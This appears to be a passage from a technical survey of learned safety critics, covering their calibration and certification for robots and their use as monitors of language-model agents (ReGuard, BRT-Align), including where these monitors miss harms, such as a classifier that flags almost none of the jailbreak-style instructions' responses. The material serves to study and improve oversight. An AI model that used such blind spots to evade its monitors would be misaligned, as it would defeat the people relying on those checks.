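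u = gᵀ(Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + δI)⁻¹g

Here g lists how much the estimate for this example changes with each network parameter. The sum runs over the training batch, and δ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. If 100 examples in the batch have the same g, u is about 0.01 for each, while u is close to 1 for an example that resembles no other. The penalty is multiplied by log(1 + u), and doubled if the estimated cost is above the batch average.

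A second step gives the most unusual examples an artificial target, which is an average over similar examples, with closer ones counting for more. This smooths the estimates but could hide a small hazard surrounded by safe states. The published formula averages the similar examples' one-step costs, but the critic is supposed to estimate a long-run total. If implemented as written, the formula would lower the estimates for unusual examples.

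In CarGoal2, a simulated car has to reach a goal among 20 hazards. Bethell and colleagues report that on this task, USC's cost gradients, the slopes the policy follows to reduce cost, had about 83% less error than a plain safety critic's. The error was 0.58 for the plain critic, 1.95 for the conservative one and 0.10 for USC. This is good evidence that the conservative critic distorted the gradients and that USC reduced the distortion.

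The other headline figure, about 40% fewer safety violations, is less impressive. The worked comparison is on CarButton1, where USC's average cost during training was 6.02, compared with 9.50 for DDPG, which has no safety mechanism. The plain critic's cost was 5.96 and the conservative critic's was 5.57, so USC was no safer than either.

Distorted slopes didn't consistently stall learning either. The conservative critic's agent earned more reward in training than the plain critic's on four of the six tasks. Deployment tests of the trained agents, with ten runs per task, also gave mixed results. The table shows the average cost. Where any of the three completed the task in fewer than 100% of runs, the completion rates are in brackets.

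| Task | Limit | Plain critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| CarGoal2 | 5 | 31.2 | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| CarButton1 | 5 | 0 (50%) | 7.9 (70%) | 15.9 (100%) |
| CarButton2 | 5 | 0 (0%) | 14.1 (80%) | 13.6 (100%) |
| FetchReach | 5 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 0.5 | 16.0 | 0.2 |

USC was the only one of the three to finish every run of the tasks that had a goal, and it had the lowest cost on four of the six tasks. But its cost was two to four times the limit on four tasks. The plain critic had zero cost on CarButton2 because its agent never completed the task. The runs were too few and varied too much for the smaller differences to mean much.

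On their own test data, the critic's error tended to rise with u, which is more encouraging than the BCPPO result for ensembles. But u depends on which examples are in the batch, not on their targets. If the log records a hundred halted runs as safe endings, u is small for all of them, so the penalty is weak even though the critic has learned the wrong answer for them.

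## Testing and certifying a learned critic

A pessimistic critic can still be wrong, so someone has to test it before relying on it. The training loss is the easiest number to check, but it can be low even when the critic's estimates are far from the true values. This is because it measures only the Bellman error, which is the gap between the critic and its own target (see the section on compounding error).

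### Why a low training loss misleads

Suppose every step costs 0.2 on an endless chain of states, γ = 0.99, and the limit on discounted cost is 19.5. The true discounted cost is then 20 in every state, which is over the limit. Critic A estimates 19 in every state. Its target is 0.2 + 0.99 × 19 = 19.01, so its Bellman error is only 0.01. Critic B's estimates alternate between 19.9 and 20.1 along the chain.

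| | Distance from the truth | Bellman error | Squared loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | Within the limit (wrong) |
| Critic B | 0.1 | 0.199 | 0.04 | Over the limit (right) |

Anyone who chose by training loss would pick critic A, whose loss is about 400 times lower.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, explain this with the equation for compounding error, rearranged. If D is again the critic's total error, which they call the value error, then

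Bellman error = D(s, a) − γ E[D(s′, a′)]

Value errors with the same sign in neighbouring states almost cancel in the Bellman error. At γ = 0.99, the average value error can range from about half to 100 times the average Bellman error.

Missing data make the loss even less informative. In the corridor from the first section, suppose the recordings stop after the step from cell 3 to cell 4. The correct estimates, 0.81 and 0.9, then have a Bellman error of zero on these data, but so do incorrect estimates such as 0.09 and 0.1.

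Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by using two methods to train critics to predict the reward of a fixed expert policy on five simulated robots. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts both the estimate and the target to close the gap between them, while fitted Q-evaluation adjusts only the estimate and takes its target from a delayed copy of the critic. The table shows the results for the humanoid robot. Value errors are percentages of the average true value, and noisier data come from a policy less like the expert.

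| Data | Residual minimisation: squared Bellman error | Value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert policy | 1.11 | 6% | 45.6 | 2% |
| Noise level 0.1 | 0.53 | 69% | 137.8 | 3% |
| Noise level 0.5 | 0.07 | 63% | 483.7 | 10% |

With residual minimisation, the Bellman error fell to a sixteenth of its original size while the value error grew tenfold. The Bellman error is still informative, because the two errors were strongly correlated among critics trained with the same method on the policy's own data. But it can't show how far a critic is from the truth, or which of two methods produced the better critic.

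### Running the policy and counting failures

A learned critic can be tested directly by running the policy from many starting states and comparing the critic's predictions with the outcomes. False-safes, the states that the critic rates safe but that lead to failure, need to be counted separately. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test runs end in failure, and the critic rated 9,900 of the starting states as safe, including 50 of those 100. It was right 99% of the time, and only 0.5% of the states it rated safe led to failure, but it missed half of the failures.

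These last two figures measure different things, and either can mislead. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which two cars had to pass each other in a narrow gap. Every starting state was safe by construction, but 286 of 100,000 runs failed. The critic had rated the starting states as safe, so it counts as having missed 100% of the failures, even though 99.7% of the runs succeeded. Feng and colleagues attribute these failures to the learned policy, since a better policy could have avoided them.

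To find out how many runs a test needs, suppose k of N runs from states rated safe end in failure. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, show that the true failure rate is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, if

Σ (N choose i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summing from i = 0 to k

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the true rate were ε. With no failures, it is (1 − ε)ᴺ. Since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05, 3,000 runs without a failure support a rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. One failure in those 3,000 runs raises the bound to 0.16%, and three raise it to 0.26%. Supporting a rate below 0.001% at the same confidence takes about 300,000 runs without a failure.

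The runs have to be independent, so 3,000 frames from one long run don't count as 3,000 tests. The result also applies only to the policy tested, so if the agent trains for another day, the test has to start again.

The starting states matter just as much, because the bound applies to the failure rate averaged over them. Suppose a robot always fails when it starts on an icy bridge, and the bridge makes up 0.05% of the test states. A test of 3,000 runs would have about a 22% chance of including no starts on the bridge. If a fifth of the robot's runs in deployment started there, at least a fifth of its runs would fail.

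Lin and Bansal also use the formula to choose a critic's threshold. For three simulated cars that had to avoid each other, an earlier method could certify only a region where no test run failed, with a volume of 0.56. Allowing a few failures raised the volume to 0.81 and lowered the guaranteed safety from 99.999% to 99.974%. Trying many thresholds on the same runs makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, but they set β to 10⁻¹⁶, so the risk would be negligible even after a thousand attempts. At 95% confidence (β = 0.05), the same search could easily produce a false certificate.

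### Shifting the threshold by past errors

Conformal calibration uses test runs to correct the critic instead of only grading it. For a reachability critic, it could work like this:

1. Stop training the critic and run the policy 99 times.
2. For each run, subtract the critic's prediction from the worst danger that occurred. A positive result means that the critic underestimated the danger.
3. Sort the 99 results from lowest to highest and take the 95th. Suppose it is 0.4.
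4. Add 0.4 to every future estimate, which is the same as lowering the safety threshold from 0 to −0.4.

The danger in a new run will then exceed the corrected estimate at most 5% of the time. This is because the new run is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 runs, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five worst. The method requires no knowledge of how the critic works. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses this kind of calibration to decide when a fallback controller should take over from a robot that might spill a bottle.

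But the 5% applies to all runs, so if only 1% of runs end in failure, a calibrated critic could miss every failure and still meet the guarantee. Mootz and colleagues avoid this by calibrating only on hazards. With 99 held-out hazards and a permitted miss rate of 5%, they would set the filter's threshold at the fifth-lowest danger score. A new hazard then has at most a 5% chance of scoring lower and getting through. However, people have to collect the hazards, and a permitted miss rate of 0.1% requires at least 999.

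The guarantee is also an average over all possible calibration sets. With 99 hazards in each set, about one set in twenty would give a filter that lets through more than 9% of hazards instead of 5%.

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives a guarantee of this average kind for whole runs. If k of N test runs fail, it puts the failure rate at (k + 1)/(N + 1). For 3,000 runs without a failure, that is 0.033%, a third of the bound from Lin and Bansal's formula. The figure is lower because the guarantee is weaker. If the true rate were 0.1%, about one tester in twenty would still see no failures in 3,000 runs and report 0.033%.

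Conformal guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change how likely they are. Turning on the filter can break this assumption because the robot then visits different states. An agent that adapts to the critic breaks it more severely, as a later section explains. The chance of at least one miss also grows with the number of hazards, as it did for the uncalibrated filter earlier. If the filter independently misses each hazard 5% of the time, at least one of ten hazards gets through about 40% of the time.

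A badly trained critic can keep the same guarantee, but usually by raising more false alarms. Mootz and colleagues measured some of these false alarms before any calibration. They grouped similar situations and actions into cells, then calculated the share of safe actions that fell in a cell with at least one hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell must block all of those safe actions to stop every recorded hazard. They compared three ways of teaching a camera-based system about safety, and a separate image encoder trained only on safety labels had the smallest overlap between safe actions and hazards. Its filter also blocked the fewest safe actions at the same permitted miss rate.

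### Recalibrating while the robot runs

Consecutive states in a run aren't exchangeable, since each depends on the one before. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, therefore keep adjusting the correction during the run. Their filter adds a margin to the critic's estimate and switches to a fallback if the result is too high. After each step, it checks whether the margin was large enough and updates a working error rate:

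α_new = α_old + η(α − miss)

Here α is the target error rate, η is a step size, and "miss" is 1 if the margin was too small and 0 otherwise. The next margin is the 1 − α_new quantile of past errors, where α_new is the updated working rate. With α = 0.2 and η = 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.04, which tends to widen the margin, and a success raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss. If the working rate starts at 0.2, the share of misses over 1,000 steps is guaranteed to be within 1.7 percentage points of 20%, even if conditions change.

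The guarantee doesn't limit when the misses happen, so they could all come at the most dangerous moments. A more basic weakness is that it defines a "miss" by the Bellman error: the critic's estimate was too far below its own target, which it computes from its estimate for the next state. At the γ of 0.98 that Huriot and colleagues use, a critic that was too low by 1 all along the approach to a distant danger would show an error of only 0.02 per step.

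In one simulated task, a car drives to goals among obstacles. With a fixed threshold, it spent 140 of 1,000 steps in states that the critic rated as unsafe. The adaptive filter reduced this to 36 steps with α = 0.2 and 20 with α = 0.1. Both filters also greatly reduced the number of goals the car reached per run, from 5.9 without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold, 1.2 with the adaptive filter at α = 0.2, and 0.8 at α = 0.1. The counts of unsafe steps rely on the critic's own ratings, so they don't show whether the car hit fewer obstacles.

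### Verified volume

A critic could avoid every false-safe by labeling every state unsafe, so Feng and colleagues also report how much of the state space it can safely approve. The learned volume is the share of states that the critic rates as safe. The verified volume is the share that remains after tightening the threshold until tests support a failure rate of at most 1%, with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. By Lin and Bansal's formula, this takes 2,292 runs if none fail.

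Their own critic learns in short time windows, working backwards from the end of the task. It corrects its estimates for each window against simulated runs before using them as the starting point for the preceding window. This correction limits how far bootstrapping errors can spread. They compared the critic with DeepReachMPC, which trains a network directly on the continuous-time reachability equation, and with conventional reinforcement learning critics.

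| | Two cars: learned | Two cars: verified | Quadrotor: learned | Quadrotor: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReachMPC | 0.7% | 0% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.2% | 0% | 67.7% | 0% |
| Feng and colleagues | 5.0% | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

The quadrotor, with its 13-dimensional state, had to fly through a gate. The reinforcement learning critic rated two thirds of the quadrotor's states as safe, yet the critic's own policy failed in every test run. The new method's low figures are partly due to the tasks, since failure was already unavoidable from most randomly chosen states.

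Verified volume depends on both the critic and its policy, so a value of 0% could mean that the critic is wrong or that the fallback policy performs badly. The measure also weights all parts of the state space equally, but an agent that pushes against its safety filter spends much of its time near the edge of the approved region, where most of the permitted 1% of failures probably are.

### Checking again on the spot

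A test that covers the whole state space tends to either need a lot of computation or be too cautious. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar et al., 2026) combines a rough test in advance with a closer one during the run. The paper tries this on a 12-dimensional problem in which a simulated drone has to overtake a rival and go through a gate before it does.

Before the race, the system simulates 158 pairs of nearby starting states and records how far apart each pair drifts. The largest gap at each time becomes a safety margin. A state gets the global certificate if the drone would still reach its target safely with this margin to spare. If the drone leaves the certified region, the system draws a ball around the nearest certified point and simulates 158 starting states inside it. If any fail, it shrinks the ball to exclude them and tries again with new samples. If the drone is outside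 the final ball too, a separate planner steers it back towards a certified region.

The system achieved a higher success rate over 500 starts than any alternative Smith and colleagues tried. Its certificates are loose, however, allowing a failure rate of up to 10% at 99.9% confidence. For a single ball chosen in advance, 158 runs without a failure would support a bound of 4.3% at the same confidence. But testing one ball after another until a batch has no failures makes it more likely that a batch passes by chance, and Smith and colleagues leave a proof for the whole procedure to future work. Their global test also sets the sample size as if only one time step mattered, while the certificate relies on all of them, so the failure rate it can guarantee is probably higher than 10%.

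The bounds apply to the sampled states, not the ones the drone meets in a race. The full calculation is also too slow. It took 0.126 seconds on average on a powerful workstation, and the drone needs a decision every 0.1 seconds.

### Proof by searching for a counterexample

Sampling can't rule out a rare failure, but a proof can. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, prove two things about a critic Q that rates an action as safe when its score is 0 or below:

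1. If Q(s, a) ≤ 0, then state s breaks no safety rule.
2. If Q(s, a) ≤ 0, then the next state s′ has some action a′ with Q(s′, a′) ≤ 0.

The first condition guarantees that the current state is safe, and the second that the next state also has an approved action. The same argument then applies at every later step. The scores don't have to be accurate, so the proof avoids most of the problems described in earlier sections.

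To check the conditions, a solver searches for a state and action that break one of them. Each hidden unit in the network is either on or off, and once these settings are fixed, each part of the network is linear. The solver rules out combinations of settings until it finds a counterexample or no combinations are left. If it finds a counterexample, the critic trains on it and the search starts again.

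This training can push the critic to rate everything as unsafe, which satisfies both conditions trivially. With a standard network, the verified safe set had size zero on all four test problems. Li and colleagues used a network that processes the state and the action in separate branches and multiplies the results, and its verified sets had sizes between 0.47 and 0.69.

The problems were small, with three to six state and action dimensions in total, and the network had 2,560 parameters. Its 128 hidden units have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations of settings, so the search could become impractical for a much larger network. The proof also requires an exact formula for how each action changes the state. If the real robot's tyres have less grip than the formula assumes, the proof is still correct for the formula but no longer applies to the robot.

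### Training the error onto the cautious side

Training can also favour one-sided errors. Ordinary training penalises a reachability critic equally for being above or below its target. But a state with V(s) ≤ 0 satisfies the two conditions above if V(s) is at least as high as both ℓ(s) and the lowest V that the agent can reach next. Training can therefore penalise only violations of this inequality, so that any remaining errors are false alarms.

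The network's structure can enforce half of this inequality. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, calculates the distance to known obstacles directly and lets the network only lower the resulting safety estimate. The network therefore can't rate a position inside a known obstacle as safe, however inaccurate it is. It can still wrongly rate a robot as safe when the robot is outside the obstacle but moving too fast to stop.

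Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) use the same structure in *ConDR* and train towards the other half of the inequality, with an extra safety margin ε. They prove that an exact solution never underestimates danger and overestimates it by at most ε times the remaining time. A second loss term keeps the estimates from drifting upwards. When they removed both this term and a smaller one with a similar effect, the critic rated every state as unsafe.

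ConDR was compared with DeepReach, which penalises errors in both directions equally. The comparison used a six-dimensional problem with two aircraft, a nine-dimensional problem with three cars and a thirteen-dimensional problem with a quadrotor.

| | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|
| 6D: doomed states rated safe | 1.23% | 0.06% |
| 6D: safe states rated unsafe | 0.32% | 0.65% |
| 6D: collisions from safe starts | 9.8% | 7.8% |
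| 9D: collisions | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| 13D: collisions | 8.1% | 5.2% |

In six dimensions, ConDR identified almost all the states from which a collision was unavoidable, yet 7.8% of runs that began in safe states still ended in a collision under its filter. The filter steers using the critic's slope, which can be inaccurate even when the critic classifies every state correctly.

The proof also requires the inequality to hold everywhere, but the trained network violated it at 1% to 3% of sampled points, compared with 25% to 52% for DeepReach. Givens and colleagues therefore sampled 200,000 points and used the size of the violations to shift the threshold. This covers 99% of the sampled space at 99.9% confidence, but the error in the remaining 1% has no limit. The margin also gives some protection against a wrong model of the dynamics. In tests where the pursuing aircraft was faster than the model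 assumed and the other slower, collisions stayed level until the mismatch was about as large as ε, which at the usual value of 0.02 is only a 2% error in speed.

Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, show that equal penalties can have a built-in bias. In continuous time, a critic can satisfy the reachability equation almost everywhere and still be wrong, because its values can have creases where the slope is undefined. For avoiding obstacles without outside disturbances, they prove that any such error makes danger look lower than it is. (The false solutions in the patrol example erred the other way, but that problem had discrete steps and no final time.)

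The critic is trained to approve as many states as possible while obeying the inequality, with repeated training on the worst violations. It takes in only obstacles close enough to matter within the time limit, so one network works for rooms of any size. On a simulated car with a three-dimensional state, it had no false-safes or collisions in nine types of scene and approved 97% to nearly 100% of the truly safe states. Six other methods had worst-case collision rates between 0.6% and 14.6%. The critic failed only in crowded scenes, where more than six obstacles were close enough to matter and the system had to merge some of them.

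On a ten-dimensional quadrotor, the collision rate was 0.004% with few obstacles and 0.16% with many. With many obstacles, the critic approved only 79% of the states known to be safe. Jang and Xiao don't claim a formal guarantee for the trained network, since it learns the inequality from samples and training doesn't ensure that the inequality holds everywhere. They also assume known dynamics, no disturbances, and obstacles that they can cover with discs or spheres.

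## Bootstrapped critics as monitors of language-model agents

Most of the tests in the previous section involved vehicles whose motion engineers can describe with equations. Nobody has such equations for a language model that shops, drives or gives advice, but the definition of a safety value still applies if someone specifies what counts as the state, the action, the danger signal and a single step.

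### From positions to text

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The fullest description of its state is all the text it has received and generated so far. An action can be the next token or a whole message. The danger signal can measure the text itself or its effects.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) presents ReGuard, a guardrail that reads a written description of the situation. Its danger signal comes from a simulator, which measures the effects of the agent's text. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) presents BRT-Align, which reads a model's internal activity as it writes and takes its danger signal from a classifier that checks the text itself for offensive language.

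| | State | Action | Danger signal | What the critic assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGuard, driving | Written position, heading and obstacles | One letter for left, right or straight on | Minus the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge | A fallback takes over |
| ReGuard, shopping | Text of the web page | The number of an item to remove | Cart total minus budget | A fallback takes over |
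| ReGuard, advice | As for driving | A sentence of up to 50 tokens to a driver | As for driving | A fallback takes over |
| BRT-Align | Internal code for the latest token | None | Probability that the text is offensive, minus 0.5 | Nobody intervenes |

BRT-Align's code has a fixed size, so a growing text raises the same problem as the compressed camera images in the first section. Karnik and Bansal also assume the model always writes its most likely next token. Deployed models often choose tokens partly at random, so the same opening can end well or badly.

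The choice of step affects how far ahead the critic can detect a failure. ReGuard applies its discount of 0.99 only at the token that ends a message, because that is when the world changes. If it discounted every token, the certain failure from the section on discounting would count as safe from 69 tokens away, which is less than two 50-token sentences, instead of from 69 messages away. BRT-Align discounts every token. If its danger signal stayed at −0.5 until an offensive word raised it to +0.5, an exact solution would miss that word from 69 tokens away.

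Discounting per message doesn't shorten the chain of backups. With one-step targets, a failure signal still takes 50 backups to cross a 50-token sentence.

Treating each token as an action also increases selection bias. ReGuard's underlying model has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. If all of them were equally dangerous and the critic's estimates had independent noise of 0.1, the lowest estimate would be too low by about 0.44, compared with 0.103 for four actions. Pandya and colleagues consider only tokens to which the original model assigns high probability, mainly to avoid gibberish, and this also reduces the bias.

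They left out another standard part of language-model training, a penalty for drifting from the original model's token probabilities. This penalty would have shifted the critic's values so that zero no longer separated safe from unsafe.

### ReGuard on the road

ReGuard is a small language model with one billion parameters. Pandya and colleagues trained it with the discounted safety equation to be both the critic and the fallback. In the driving task, a simulated car moves at constant speed and covers about five metres between decisions, with two obstacles on the way to a goal. A guardrail that only blocks bad actions does not help here, because the car keeps moving.

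The paper compares ReGuard with a "privileged" guardrail that received the exact state instead of text, and with general-purpose language models told to act as safety filters. The table gives the results in this report's terms. An action is beyond rescue if the guardrail's own fallback takes over afterwards and still fails. It is rescuable if the best available fallback could have kept the car safe.

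| Guardrail | Runs that failed | Actions beyond rescue rated safe | Rescuable actions rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | 13.2% | 0% | 0% |
| ReGuard | 18.8% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 59.4% | 8% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.8% | 95% | 3% |

The 44% comes from a reported true-negative rate of 0.56. "Positive" means safe in that paper, so ReGuard flagged 56% of the actions that its own fallback could not recover from and approved the rest. If one in ten proposed actions were unrecoverable, about 5% of the actions it approved would be too.

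Pandya and colleagues conclude that the critic overestimates its fallback's ability to recover. ReGuard also agreed almost perfectly with the privileged guardrail on whether any safe action exists in a given state, with an F1 score (which combines misses and false alarms) of 0.99 out of 1. Both results can hold because the critic seems to have learned which situations an excellent driver could still recover from, while the fallback that takes over is a worse driver. Discounting is unlikely to explain the overestimate, because the car also has to reach a goal, and in such tasks discounting makes an exact critic too cautious.

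The 18.8% failure rate comes from runs in which ReGuard was in control throughout, so it mostly measures the fallback's performance and provides little information about the monitor's.

A separate experiment used ReGuard as a filter on three other language models. The main comparison was with a classifier modelled on LlamaGuard, a widely used content filter, and trained to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate crash. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because it responded to danger by stopping, which ended the simulation before the crash. With the classifier, the car reached its goal no more often than without a filter. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

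Giving the classifier a good fallback driver hardly helped. That driver had learned from the privileged guardrail's choices and failed in only 16.2% of runs when it drove the whole way. As a fallback, it took over too late because the classifier raised no alarm until a crash was one step away.

This is good evidence for looking several steps ahead, but not for bootstrapping in particular, because Pandya and colleagues didn't test a critic trained on the outcomes of complete runs, which would also look ahead. The general-purpose models in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge the situations much better.

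### Eight shopping carts and a simulated driver

In the shopping task, the agent can remove up to five items from a cart and has to get the total under $50. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o with no special training. The untrained version of ReGuard's own model succeeded from five. Seven out of eight is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%, so eight carts are too few to show which model is better. The best strategy is always to remove the five most expensive items, which a short program could do without a critic.

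In the advice task, ReGuard writes a sentence to a driver, played by another language model. ReGuard's prompt includes the privileged guardrail's answer for which way the car should turn, so the task mainly tests persuasion. When ReGuard advised at every step, 15.1% of runs failed, against 16.6% for its untrained version. The gap was wider with a driver who did the opposite of any advice that didn't sound urgent: 46.5% of runs failed with ReGuard and 56.7% with the untrained version.

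When ReGuard gave advice only if its critic flagged the driver's plan, failures fell from 54.7% without advice to 25.4%, and from 67.8% to 57.1% with the driver who needed urgency. It intervened at 62% and 72% of steps, respectively, which would be a lot of advice for a human driver.

### Two critics for offensive text

Karnik and Bansal trained two critics for each of five open language models. Both were small networks that read the same internal codes. One bootstrapped with Fisac's equation, and the other, which was supervised, learned to predict the finished response's offensiveness score at each token. The table shows the results for Llama2-7b, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

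| Monitor | Unsafe completions caught | Safe completions cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped | 98.5% ± 0.7 | 75.0% ± 5.8 |
| Supervised | 96.0% ± 0.4 | 84.0% ± 0.9 |
| RE-Control | 0.0% | 100% |
| SAP | 100% | 0.5% ± 0.3 |

The bootstrapped critic had a lower false-safe rate than the supervised one (1.5% against 4.0%), but it raised more false alarms. On one of the test sets, about 14% of Llama2-7b's responses were unsafe. At that rate, about 39% of the bootstrapped critic's alarms would be genuine, compared with about 50% of the supervised critic's. The bootstrapped critic's false-alarm rate also varied about six times as much between training runs, so it would be harder to predict for a single trained copy.

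It also raised its first correct alarm earlier. Averaged over three datasets, that alarm came at about token 10 on Llama2-7b, compared with token 13 for the supervised critic. The gap was largest on gpt-oss-20b, at token 12 compared with token 29 for the supervised critic.

None of this isolates the effect of bootstrapping, because the two critics learned to predict different targets. Suppose a response quotes an insult and then condemns it. The classifier might give the text an offensiveness of 0.7 just after the insult and 0.3 at the end. With a threshold of 0.5, the bootstrapped critic should raise an alarm, because it learns to predict the worst score still to come, while the supervised critic shouldn't, because it learns to predict the final score. The test uses only the final score as the truth, so it counts the bootstrapped critic's alarm as false even though that critic predicted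 its own target correctly. Karnik and Bansal attribute both the bootstrapped critic's extra caution and its earlier warnings to this difference in targets.

The bootstrapped critic also started from the supervised critic's trained parameters, and training phased in the bootstrapped part of its loss over ten passes through the data, so the result can't show how well bootstrapping would have done from scratch. A monitor that raises more alarms tends to raise them earlier, so a fair comparison of warning times would first set both critics to the same false-alarm rate.

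A third critic, trained directly on the worst score in the rest of each recorded response, would settle most of this. It would need no bootstrapping and no new data. (Chen and colleagues included this kind of critic in the λ-Reachability experiments.)

RE-Control's failure as a baseline matters here because it is also a value function trained by a Bellman recursion. It cleared almost everything, safe or unsafe, while SAP, which draws a geometric boundary around safe responses, flagged almost everything. Karnik and Bansal don't explain why RE-Control failed. They describe a warm start only for their own bootstrapped critic, which might account for part of the difference between it and RE-Control, but the two methods also have different targets.

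### Thousands of tokens

More evidence about token-by-token critics comes from the training of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Many developers have used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which a critic estimates the final reward from an unfinished response and training favours tokens that seem to raise the estimate. These critics predict whether an answer will be correct, not whether it will do harm. But each token is a step and the only reward comes at the end, just as a monitor might learn about harm only when a task finishes.

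Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that ordinary PPO made a 32-billion-parameter model worse at mathematics and its answers much shorter. They traced this to two faults in the critic.

One cause was the critic's starting point. Developers usually start the critic as a copy of a reward model, which has learned to score only finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. The critic's estimate therefore rises as a response gets longer, whether or not the reasoning is good. If it rises by 0.001 per token, every token looks like a small improvement, and these improvements add up most for tokens with many others after them. Training therefore favoured early tokens over late ones, and the responses got shorter.

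A danger critic could inherit the same fault from a classifier trained only on finished texts. BRT-Align's classifier was trained on complete tweets, but the method applies it to an unfinished response at every token.

The other fault was the length of the chain. PPO's targets usually blend different numbers of steps as TD(λ) does, with λ = 0.95, so the final reward reaches a token k places earlier with a weight of 0.95ᵏ. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up also from ByteDance, points out that this weight is only 0.006 at 100 tokens. For tokens further from the end, the target consists almost entirely of the critic's own estimates.

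This setting has no discounting, so a λ below 1 only slows learning and doesn't change the correct solution. At λ = 0.95 the average target spans 20 tokens, so the signal from a wrong answer would need about 400 backups to travel back 8,000 tokens, or fewer if the network generalises well between positions. Until then, the estimates for early tokens depend mostly on how the critic was initialised, which makes the first fault worse.

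Both papers made the same two repairs, training the critic in advance on complete responses from a fixed policy and giving it Monte Carlo targets (λ = 1) throughout. The table shows scores out of 100 on AIME, an American mathematics contest.

| | Yuan and colleagues | VAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Without Monte Carlo targets for the critic in main training | 29.4 | 33 |
| Without training the critic in advance | – | 11 |
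| Complete method | 41.9 | 60 |

Removing either of VAPO's repairs to the critic lowered its score by at least 27 points, compared with 5 to 15 points for removing any one of its five other changes.

The remedy here was to train the critic on Monte Carlo targets instead of bootstrapped ones, but it may not transfer to rare harms. Each response got a score of 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, and if both outcomes are common, a few responses give a useful estimate of the average. If one response in a thousand did serious damage, Monte Carlo targets would have the high variance described in the section on bias and variance. Yuan and colleagues also found that the policy itself still learned better with λ at 0.95 or 0.99 than at 1.

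Monte Carlo targets have another weakness when the only reward comes at the end, because every token in a response then has the same target y. If the critic's estimates for the T tokens are v₁ to v_T, with mean v̄, their squared error splits into two parts:

Σ(vₜ − y)² = T(v̄ − y)² + Σ(vₜ − v̄)²

The last term penalises any change in the estimate within a response. With unlimited data this does no harm, because the critic can learn from differences between responses which changes are real. In practice it can flatten the estimates. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that PPO critics' estimates stay comparatively flat within each response, and gives this penalty as one possible cause, along with the many near-identical updates from neighbouring tokens. *TPPO* (2026) likewise finds that standard PPO critics fail to track how the value changes from token to token.

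A flat critic may still be good at distinguishing risky tasks from safe ones. But it would be poor at detecting when a safe task turns dangerous, which is when a fallback would have to act.

In controlled tests, *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that making the critic larger did not reliably reduce its error, which depended heavily on the random seed. It proposes a critic that reasons in words before giving an estimate. *Start Classifying* (2026) keeps the usual training recipe but has the critic choose among categories of value instead of predicting a single number. *SPPO* (2026) treats the whole response as one action, which removes the long chain. That suits training, but a monitor built this way could not give an estimate until the response was finished.

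### Where the danger signal comes from

Even a perfect critic would only predict its danger signal, and for language-model agents that signal is often another learned model.

BRT-Align uses the same offensiveness classifier to train the critic and to score every test. If the classifier is wrong about a response, a critic that repeats the mistake is scored as correct. Offensiveness is also a narrow kind of harm, as Karnik and Bansal acknowledge. One of their test sets, UltraSafety, consists of harmful instructions written to get past a model's safeguards. The classifier marked only 0.8% of Falcon-7B's responses to them as unsafe, compared with 9% on a set of prompts chosen to provoke toxic language. Falcon-7B is a raw pretrained model, so it is unlikely to have refused nearly all the instructions. More likely, the classifier misses harmful text that contains no insults.

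*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) trains robot policies that take images and written instructions and output movements. It uses a vision-language model to score each camera image on several questions about danger, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room there is to manoeuvre. A simple regression, fitted to one label per run for whether anything unsafe happened, then converts the weighted total of these scores into a danger signal. Every image from an unsafe run gets the unsafe label, including those from before anything went wrong.

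Just before contact, when the signal mattered most, the best version had an AUROC of only 0.61 on 160 wheeled-robot test positions, picked to include many dangerous ones. A smaller judge with the original questions did no better than chance because it gave every question about an image the same score.

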